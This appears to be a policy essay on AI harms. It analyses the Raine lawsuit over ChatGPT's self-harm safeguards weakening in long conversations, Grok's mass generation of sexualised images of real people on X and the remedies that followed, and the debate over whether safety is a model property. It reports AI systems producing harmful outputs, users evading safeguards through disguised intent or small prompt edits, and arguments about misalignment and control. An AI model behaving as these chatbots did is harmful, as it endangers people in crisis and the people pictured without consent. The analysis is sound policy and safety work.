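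OpenAI also disputes the family's account of the conversations. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), and that he disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the family quoted selected parts of chats that need more context.

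These are better arguments than the terms of use. If Adam persistently misled the model, a more careful design might also have failed. But the 100 referrals could help either side, since each one also suggests that the system had detected something wrong.

The weakest part of the defence is the word "unforeseeable". On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, a user who mentions suicide first gets a hotline number, but after many more messages gets an answer that breaks the safety rules. Even if OpenAI understood this weakness only later, it had been training its models for more than two years to handle conversations about self-harm, so it must have expected people to have them.

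The Raines' lawyers call the explanation about long conversations a distraction. They say ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If they are right, making the safeguards last longer would solve only part of the problem.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Safety training only makes some replies more likely than others, and several things can weaken its effect as a conversation grows:

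- If most of the training examples were short, a conversation of several hundred messages is unlike anything the model practised on.
- The model tends to continue patterns. After 200 warm, agreeable replies, another one is more likely, and if the model has accepted that the user is writing a story, it may keep treating later requests as fiction.
- A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an early warning sign may drop out of view. Even if it doesn't, it may have little influence among thousands of later words.
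- A classifier that checks one message at a time will miss a danger that is apparent only from several messages together.

OpenAI did not say how much each of these contributes. Tests that ask a single question can't detect any of them. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's single-question test for self-harm instructions but 73.5% on a later test with several exchanges per conversation. The later test may have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. But the perfect score was very weak evidence of how the model would respond to somebody who talked to it for hours a day.

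### Why a usage rule does little here

The threat of losing an account is unlikely to deter someone who is thinking about suicide, and closing the account may remove the one place where that person was talking about it. The rule is more useful against other users, such as someone who sets up a chatbot to encourage others to harm themselves.

Children are even less likely to read the terms, and California law lets minors cancel most contracts they make. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but ChatGPT did not check that they had it.

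The rule is also confusing for people in distress. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond supportively when someone mentions suicide, so users have good reason to think they may raise the subject. They can't easily tell when seeking support becomes prohibited use.

### The technical measures that followed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can limit how the teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. That month, it also began routing some sensitive messages to models that reason for longer before they answer. It retrained its default model in October and began predicting users' ages in January 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next.

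Each measure can fail in two directions:

| Measure | How it can miss someone at risk | How it can burden someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | The parents never set them up, or the teenager opens another account | A false alarm reveals private thoughts to a parent |
| Age prediction | It takes a teenager for an adult | It takes an adult for a teenager and restricts the account |
| Routing | It overlooks distress that the user hides or jokes about | A novelist loses the model they chose |
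| Retraining | The new behaviour fails in unfamiliar conversations | The model recites hotline numbers to people who only want to talk |
| Safety summaries | The note leaves out an important sign, or expires | An old crisis affects the answer to a harmless question |

The Raines object that parental controls are optional and shift responsibility to families. They cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls within minutes. Their claim that the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide seems too strong, because Carrier Management (2025) describes alerts about teenagers in distress and OpenAI says it sends them. But the alerts reach only parents who have linked their accounts, and teenagers who hide their distress may also avoid linking accounts.

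Without relying on parents, OpenAI's age prediction system estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the person uses it and what they use it for. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings, and adults can correct a mistake by proving their age.

Even a fairly accurate system makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose that 100,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users are minors, and that the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would treat 10,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, so a third of the people with teenage settings would be adults.

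Measures based on age also leave out most of the people in these lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the people who died in five of the wrongful death claims: 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls and age prediction could have helped at most two of these five. The other three measures also apply to adults, as would the trusted contact feature OpenAI announced in February 2026, which notifies someone an adult user has chosen in advance.

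Some users complained in September 2025 that OpenAI had moved their messages to another model without telling them. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT would name the model if asked. This is better than the hidden limits that Anthropic briefly put on Fable 5, but few people in distress would think to ask. If the switch is visible, however, the user may stop confiding in the chatbot.

### How many people, and how much better the answers are

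In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same percentage would be more than 1.35 million people a week.

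This estimate doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any service with so many users will have many who are suicidal, and some may have got help because of what it told them. The detector behind the estimate can also miss veiled signs and flag harmless messages. A month earlier, Altman had estimated that about 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died by suicide. He based this rough guess on worldwide suicides and ChatGPT's share of the world's population, so it doesn't measure what the chatbot contributed.

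OpenAI published test results along with its October estimate. The Decoder reports that the share of answers meeting OpenAI's standards in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. It deliberately chose hard cases, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a valid estimate of how many people get a bad answer.

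The standard for a good answer is uncertain. OpenAI asked clinicians to rate answers, and those who rated the same answer agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement must reflect uncertainty about what helps.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its latest changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't give the starting rate. If that means the share of safe responses rose by half, the starting rate was at most about 67%, because a higher rate would have risen above 100%. That is well below the 95% rate from the previous October. The May tests were probably harder, since OpenAI designed them so that the risk emerged gradually. For risks that emerged across several conversations, the improvement was 39%.

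There is less independent evidence. In a 2025 study, researchers at RAND and elsewhere asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots generally handled the least and most dangerous questions as clinicians would want, but were inconsistent on those in between. The lead author, Ryan McBain, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots occupy a "gray zone" between treatment, advice and companionship. The study tested single questions on models that companies have since replaced, so it can't confirm or refute OpenAI's later figures for long conversations.

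### How the duty moved back to companies

The most important early ruling came in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes.

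Courts have usually refused to extend strict product liability to ideas, such as the advice in a book. Conway treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

The distinction is easy to apply to complaints about missing age checks or a memory feature that encourages attachment. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT's replies, because each sentence is both a result of the design and a piece of text. Conway's ruling was also preliminary and doesn't bind courts in California. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court will test the ruling in her case. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service".

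Plaintiffs face two other obstacles. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what other people post. Mondaq reports that plaintiffs in AI cases argue that this protection doesn't cover human-like design, persistent memory or features that keep people talking. Some states also require a physical injury for product liability, and a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims for lack of one. The requirement shouldn't stop claims over a death, but it could stop claims from people who say a chatbot damaged their mental health.

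California's legislature regulated companion chatbots without waiting for the courts. Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, defines them as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, but there the attorney general enforces it.

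The word "knows" weakens the protection for minors, because a company that never estimates its users' ages has fewer duties. The duty to have a suicide protocol avoids this problem because it applies to users of every age. It is somewhat unclear whether the definition covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, though whatever the company calls its assistant, someone who confides in it every night is using it as a companion.

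In early 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine case. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause a related case about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled on whether two courts could proceed at once, not on whether ChatGPT was defective. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the Raines' original suit, filed three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the families were still waiting in late 2026 for courts to decide whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

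### The case for leaving responsibility with users and parents

Suicide usually has several causes, and a company sees only what a person types. Parents can notice that a child has stopped eating or seeing friends, and can take the child to a doctor. Most adults who discuss death with a chatbot are in no danger and may want to talk frankly without being lectured. Altman wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT's new restrictions had made it less useful to many people with no mental health problems.

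This is a good argument against treating every sad conversation as an emergency, but it doesn't show that the company should do less once its own system has flagged hundreds of messages. The Raines say they had no way to see their son's conversations, and parents can't act on a warning that only the company has.

Age checks also create a privacy risk. An adult whom the system mistakes for a child may have to submit a selfie or an identity document, and these records can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor held to review age disputes. Alerts to parents are risky too, because a parent may be the cause of a teenager's distress, and a teenager who learns that a chatbot reports to their family may stop talking to anyone.

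Companies can reduce these risks without giving up the checks. Age prediction spares most adults from showing a document, although the company has to analyse their behaviour. When a company does check documents, it can delete them immediately afterwards. It can also send an alert that a child may need help without including the conversation. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. It later said it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal minor, and the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. Treating minors differently is sensible, but it means a wrong guess about someone's age now has larger consequences.

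The objections are therefore strongest against collecting documents from everyone, and much weaker against improving the model's responses. A model that responds well in a crisis protects both adults and children without requiring them to identify themselves.

### The four questions

OpenAI described the problem as misuse because it needed a legal defence. Deaths and lawsuits did more than new research to move responsibility back to the company. OpenAI knew about the weakness in long conversations before the Raines sued, but announced most of its new measures afterwards.

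The misuse defence places responsibility on people in crisis, who are the least able to take it on. Parents gained some powers, but these are limited. OpenAI retrained its model within about two months of the lawsuit, which shows that it could have acted earlier.

Nobody knows whether harm fell. OpenAI's test scores improved, but there is no public count of deaths or suicide attempts after conversations with chatbots, and it would be hard to tell what part the chatbot played in each.

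OpenAI kept testing its models, but its updates of February and May 2026 did not repeat the estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because chatbots detect distress better, so regulators will also need to know how many users in distress the chatbots missed.

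## Grok's sexualised images: from blaming users to blocking the output

In the Raine lawsuit, the user OpenAI accused of misuse was the person who died. The users X blamed for Grok's sexualised images were hurting other people, who had usually taken no part in the conversation.

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. It has an account on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can address it in a conversation and get a public answer. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making a fake intimate image used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private and publishing it elsewhere. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the result in the same conversation.

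### Three remedies in ten days

People had used Grok to make sexualised images since at least May 2025, but requests multiplied after xAI released a new image-editing feature in late December. The dates below come mainly from X's posts, regulators' notices and news reports, including a running list by Futurism.

| Date | X and Musk | Governments and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | Musk posts laughing emojis about a picture of a toaster in a bikini | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors |
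| 4 January | X threatens users who prompt Grok to make illegal content | |
| 5 January | | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image replies to paying subscribers | Japan asks X for improvements |
| 10–11 January | Musk accuses the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
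| 14 January | Musk says he knows of no naked images of minors made by Grok; X later announces a technical block | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 15 January | Journalists report that the block isn't fully working | Ofcom welcomes the block but continues its investigation |

### How many images Grok made

Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The figure comes from separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It is roughly consistent with an analysis reported by Bloomberg, which found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours in early January. At that rate, 1.8 million images would take about 11 days.

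The Paris non-profit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of these people presented as women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. "Minimal attire" is a broad category, and the people in these images may not have been real or may have consented.

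*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is less certain than the total because age is hard to judge from a picture. Even a large error, though, would leave thousands of such images.

### Punishing users

In its post of 4 January, which Zeale reproduces, X said that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. X said it would treat anyone who prompted Grok to make such content like someone who uploads it.

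Fontana and colleagues' data give some idea of what suspensions could achieve. Between 19 February and 27 March, they found 1,526 public conversations, from 839 users, in which someone asked Grok for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. If X had banned each user immediately after their first such conversation in the sample, it would have prevented 687 of the conversations, or 45%. The other 839 would still have happened because each was a user's first, and most users appeared only once.

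Bans might do better than this, because the sample misses many of each user's other requests. They might also do worse, because a banned user can open another account. They are worth using either way, since nine people accounted for a fifth of the cases, but a user is only ever banned after harming at least one person.

Criminal law is even slower. Irish police had 200 investigations into Grok images in mid-January and 244 by early March. The threat also covered only illegal content, and a fake picture of an adult in a bikini may be legal in many countries.

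### Charging for the tool

Requiring payment discourages casual users and leaves a record that may help the police identify an offender. It is a much weaker check than vetting users, because a bank card doesn't show what its owner intends to do.

The 9 January limit also applied only to Grok's replies on X. According to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*, people who didn't pay could still make sexualised images on the separate Grok app. Paying users could continue as before. Fontana and colleagues collected all their cases while the limit was in force, so if it worked as X announced, all 839 users were paying subscribers. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit that criticised X for earning money from the feature without dealing with the danger.

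### Where a block can go

In a 14 January statement quoted by TechSpot, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked such edits worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of the same kind only where they are illegal.

A developer can check for abuse at three points, and each check makes its own mistakes:

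| What the software checks | What it can miss | What it can block by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The uploaded photograph, for real people or children | A teenager who looks like an adult | A user who wants to repair an old family photograph |
| The request, for sexual wording | A request for a "bunny suit", or a costume supplied as a second picture | A clothes shop that wants to show its model in swimwear |
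| The finished image, for nudity | A sexual pose in which the person is dressed | Medical illustrations and copies of classical paintings |

No check can detect consent. A stranger and the woman in the photograph could upload the same file with the same request.

Fontana and colleagues found that users often got sexualised images through small edits. In 60% of cases they asked for more revealing clothing, in 20% for a different pose or camera angle, and in only 5% specifically for swimwear. The block may have stopped most bikini requests and pushed users towards other costumes, but there are no comparable figures from before it.

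They recommend checking the whole conversation before anything is published, including the original photograph, any reference picture, the request and the result. Comparing the original with the result would catch an edit that removes clothing, without flagging a photo of someone already wearing a bikini. The check would still make mistakes, as even the three researchers who labelled a test sample sometimes disagreed about whether a person was real or an image was intimate.

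### Did the block work?

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. X announced its block only on 14 January, so the payment limit, or safeguards that X had not announced, probably caused much of the fall. AI Forensics also found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the account on X.

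Fontana and colleagues made the best later measurement. They used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Of these, 50,041 contained an image by Grok that the team could still examine. An AI model flagged 2,643 as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person pictured, and leaving these out lowers the rate to 2.94%.

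The sample is large enough that judgement is a bigger source of error than chance, and only one person did the final review. The researchers could not check 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed some of them. The sample also excludes private use. The 3% isn't comparable with AI Forensics' 10%, because minimal attire includes swimwear that nobody objected to. The sample does show that abuse continued for weeks after the block, exceeding 6% of image conversations on one day.

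Reuters also got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This should have been an easy case, because Reuters stated the lack of consent in the request. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) relayed an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform.

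### Removing images after publication

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Britain has introduced a 48-hour rule too, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026).

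Removal has an advantage over prevention because it works whichever tool made the image, whereas xAI's block does nothing about fakes from downloadable models. But the victim has to find the image first, and an image can spread widely on a social network in 48 hours. In January 2024, a fake image of the singer Taylor Swift had more than 47 million views on X before it came down. At its early January pace, Grok would have made about 320,000 more sexualised images in 48 hours. The American law also covers only nudity and sexual acts, so it leaves out many of the edits Grok's users asked for.

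Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members' names linked to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women's. Only eight members had manipulated images online at the time. For others, they found pages that put an undressing tool next to the politician's biography, or search entries left over from sites that had closed. Taking down an image therefore doesn't always stop a victim's name from being linked to deepfake pornography.

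A deadline may still help a great deal. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers reported images to X as either non-consensual nudity or copyright infringement. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement. So X could act fast when a complaint had legal force.

### What the regulators achieved

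| Authority | Action in 2026 | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove certain tools |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Still deciding in October whether X broke the law |
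| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No decision by 3 December |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Investigated Grok | Found in June that it had violated privacy law |

The national blocks got the quickest results because X lost its Grok users in those countries until it satisfied their governments. The blocks also cut off everyone who used Grok to look things up or check a claim, and a government could use the same power to block a chatbot that criticises it.

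Ofcom must show that X breached a legal duty. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the British Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from seeing illegal content. This duty applies more clearly to a picture that Grok posts on X than to one it makes privately in its own app, and Ofcom (2026) acknowledged in February that the Act has limitations for AI chatbots. In October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints, after X changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not proved their age.

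The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The duty to assess risks achieves very little if a platform can leave its riskiest feature out of the assessment.

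The EU has since added a more direct rule. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act prohibits systems designed to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits selling systems that lack reasonable measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as an example of such a measure. Like the American car law of 1966, this policy fix requires a technical one. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

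The ban covers intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts, so an edit that puts someone in a bikini may remain legal even though X says it blocks them. Just before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. It is too early to call that a failure, but many such sites operate from countries where a European fine is hard to collect.

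### Who made the picture?

X held that users are responsible for what they ask Grok to make, and Musk said that Britain wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). Both points have some merit. The users knew what they were asking for, and nobody prosecutes the maker of a photo editor when a customer fakes a nude. Satire of the powerful has often been crude, and a broad block also stops some of it. One user in Fontana and colleagues' sample, for example, asked for Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume.

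But the comparison with a photo editor doesn't work well. Someone who fakes a nude by hand needs skill and time, and must then publish it themselves. Grok's users supplied only a sentence and, often, a legal photograph. xAI's system then made the sexualised image and published it from its own account. X promised to treat these users as if they had uploaded illegal content, but the illegal image did not exist until Grok made it.

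Concern for satire is a reason to treat politicians differently from private citizens, and to block sexual edits without blocking mockery in general. It doesn't justify editing images to undress a schoolgirl or a neighbour. Fontana and colleagues classed about 23% of the people targeted as private individuals, though their software identified people's public roles correctly only half the time.

### Would X have acted without regulators?

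X took more than seven months after the first reports to block the images, and its first response to the scandal was to threaten users. It introduced the payment limit four days after Ofcom contacted it, and the technical block two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The timing suggests that regulators mattered, but journalists were also asking X's investors for comment, and American senators wanted Apple and Google to remove the apps. Public anger can be enough to make some companies act. Microsoft changed its image generator after the Taylor Swift fakes in 2024 without an order from a regulator.

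The best evidence that legal pressure led to the block is that X stopped Grok from generating new images of real people in revealing clothing only in places where the law prohibits them. A company acting mainly out of concern for the people pictured would have had little reason to limit the protection to those places. Without legal pressure, X might eventually have acted on the worst images, but it probably would have done less, and later.

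### The four questions

X changed its approach because of incentives. The evidence that Grok would undress people had been public since May 2025, and X acted when the images became a scandal and governments threatened its business.

Responsibility moved from users to the company, which acted within days. Victims still carry much of the burden, because the removal laws depend on them to find and report the images.

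By mid-January, sexualised images made up a much smaller share of Grok's output on X, so measured harm there almost certainly fell. Whether it kept falling is unknown, and some users may have moved to Grok's own app or to other undressing tools.

Most of the public data on Grok's images came from outside X. Fontana and colleagues requested data under the Digital Services Act in late 2025, but X refused, so they collected it in a way that probably broke the platform's rules. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles complaints about hate and terrorism, but it has published no similar count for Grok's images.

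## Should safety be built into the model or into its use? The general argument

No check on Grok's pictures could detect consent, because consent depends on facts outside the request. Some researchers think most misuse also depends on such facts, and that changing the model is the wrong way to prevent it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued this in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

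### What the model doesn't know

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models could write persuasive, personalized phishing emails. But the text of such an email is ordinary, and might just mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model.

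Their argument has four premises, the last of which they leave mostly unstated:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model often lacks that information, and an attacker can withhold it.
3. A safeguard that lacks the information will miss harmful uses, block legitimate ones, or both.
4. These mistakes usually make such a safeguard a poor main defence.

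They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the email. A company that runs its own model can also look for misuse afterwards. That is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account and may have the finished attack as evidence of intent.

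Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They still think refusing to make any nude images is a reasonable choice:

| Request | Does the harm depend on context? | What refusing every such request would block |
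|---|---|---|
| An email that asks someone to open a link | Yes | Most marketing and office email |
| A nude image of an adult | Yes, on consent | Some art and medical illustration |
| Help with growing cells in a laboratory | Yes | Most work in biotechnology |
| A sexual image of a child | No | Nothing legitimate |

The argument is about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and they agree that studying models makes sense when the danger is that people will trust wrong legal or medical answers.

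Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest a reason people want safety to be a property of models. If it were, a company could test a model, release it and accept liability only when its guarantees failed. The same wish can distort testing. A developer that finds a dangerous answer can retrain the model and avoid bad publicity, but retraining can't fix a model that helps with an attack through harmless-looking steps. A developer that found this problem would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous tool, so it is better off not looking. They therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of red-teaming.

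### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in May 2024 in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, that safety is *sometimes* a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. He argued that other measures belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use it, and that choosing where to intervene takes skill. He objected to blanket statements that rule out either model-level or outside measures.

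O'Keefe can accept that harm depends on context and that the model often lacks that context, but his position conflicts with the fourth premise, at least as a general rule. A safeguard that can't tell good uses from bad ones is still worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking legitimate work, and that balance differs between subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor's own view of nude images is an example.

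The two sides also mean different things by "property". A painkiller's safety depends on the dose and the patient, so strictly speaking it isn't a property of the pill, but a manufacturer can still make a less toxic pill. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can fully judge a model's safety without considering its use, but O'Keefe is right that this doesn't settle where to fix problems. Their titles exaggerate the disagreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless. The remaining question is how often a blunt safeguard is worth its drawbacks, which people can only answer subject by subject.

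Others dispute the second premise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying the missing context by verifying users, for instance through their institution. An attacker can easily invent a reason for a request, but faking a job at a hospital is harder. Vetted access to biology models rests on this reasoning. It combines a technical fix with a policy fix, because someone has to decide whom to trust.

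AI agents weaken the second premise too. In the phishing example, the attacker's own software combines the steps, and the model receives only one of them. An agent that searches for a target, writes the email and then uses the stolen password has information about nearly the whole crime. A careful attacker can still divide the work between several accounts, but the agent then saves the attacker less work.

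### The dispute since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In 2024 they had called jailbreaks "potentially fixable", but now they wrote that training models to refuse was inherently brittle and that this was unlikely to be fixable. They did credit such training with reducing biased outputs and discouraging casual attackers. The best-defended models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak than that passage suggests, but this doesn't affect the phishing example, which requires no jailbreak.

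They also objected to the proposal to give models more context. To judge a user's intentions, a model might need extensive access to that person's private information, which attackers could then steal. Such access would violate the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs. The objection is strong against letting a model read someone's messages, but much weaker against a single check of where they work.

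The 2025 essay extended the argument to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Here too, Narayanan and Kapoor put the primary defences downstream, in measures such as better cybersecurity and human control over important decisions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough. The argument about misuse doesn't by itself apply to misalignment, because it depends on a person hiding the context from the model. A misaligned model would be the source of the danger and might know more about the situation than its supervisors.

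In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also from the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose giving governments broad powers to stop companies from releasing models. They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would improve the screening of DNA orders, for example, and help schools, hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws. They concede that restricting access to advanced models "might be helpful in the short run", but think downloadable models would catch up within a few months. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had also urged adaptation, as a complement to controls on which systems developers build and how those systems spread.

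Advocates of resilience acknowledge two weaknesses in it. It needs many institutions to act together, which the American government does badly, and it makes the rest of society pay. A hospital that strengthens its defences against AI-assisted attacks, for example, is paying for a problem the developer helped create. This is a good reason to expect developers to do what they can first, even if it isn't enough.

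In May 2024, O'Keefe questioned part of the case for resilience, arguing that wide access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defenders. A year later, he and three co-authors proposed *Law-Following AI*, the idea that developers should build AI agents to obey a broad range of existing laws and that the law should impose duties on the agents directly. In January 2026, he co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* with Kolt, Caputo and others, which also uses law as a guide for AI behaviour.

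These proposals combine policy and technical fixes, because a legislature writes the rule and engineers train the model to follow it. They don't solve the problem of missing context, since a law-abiding model that writes one email still can't see the fake web page. They also leave gaps in the law open. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe works, acknowledges in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that clever AI systems will be good at finding loopholes, and that law-following AI "on its own" cannot stop them from using those loopholes.

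### Upstream and downstream safety

Long before chatbots existed, safety engineers assessed products in the settings where people use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this traditional work "downstream" safety. For example, the same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home, where it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, and in a factory, where the main danger may be to the staff who repair it. In "upstream" safety, developers of general models test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards before anyone has chosen a particular use.

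Downstream engineers start with a hazard, a situation that could hurt someone, such as a pump that delivers a drug too fast. They trace the hazard back to the faults that could cause it, and they trace each part's known faults forward to their effects. They design the product so that no single fault causes the hazard. They then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

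Upstream tests don't supply most of this. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas developers were reporting jailbreak success rates in the tens of per cent when McDermid and colleagues wrote. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for, since a jailbreak may embarrass the owner of a recipe assistant but could kill people if the model is an agent in a chemical plant.

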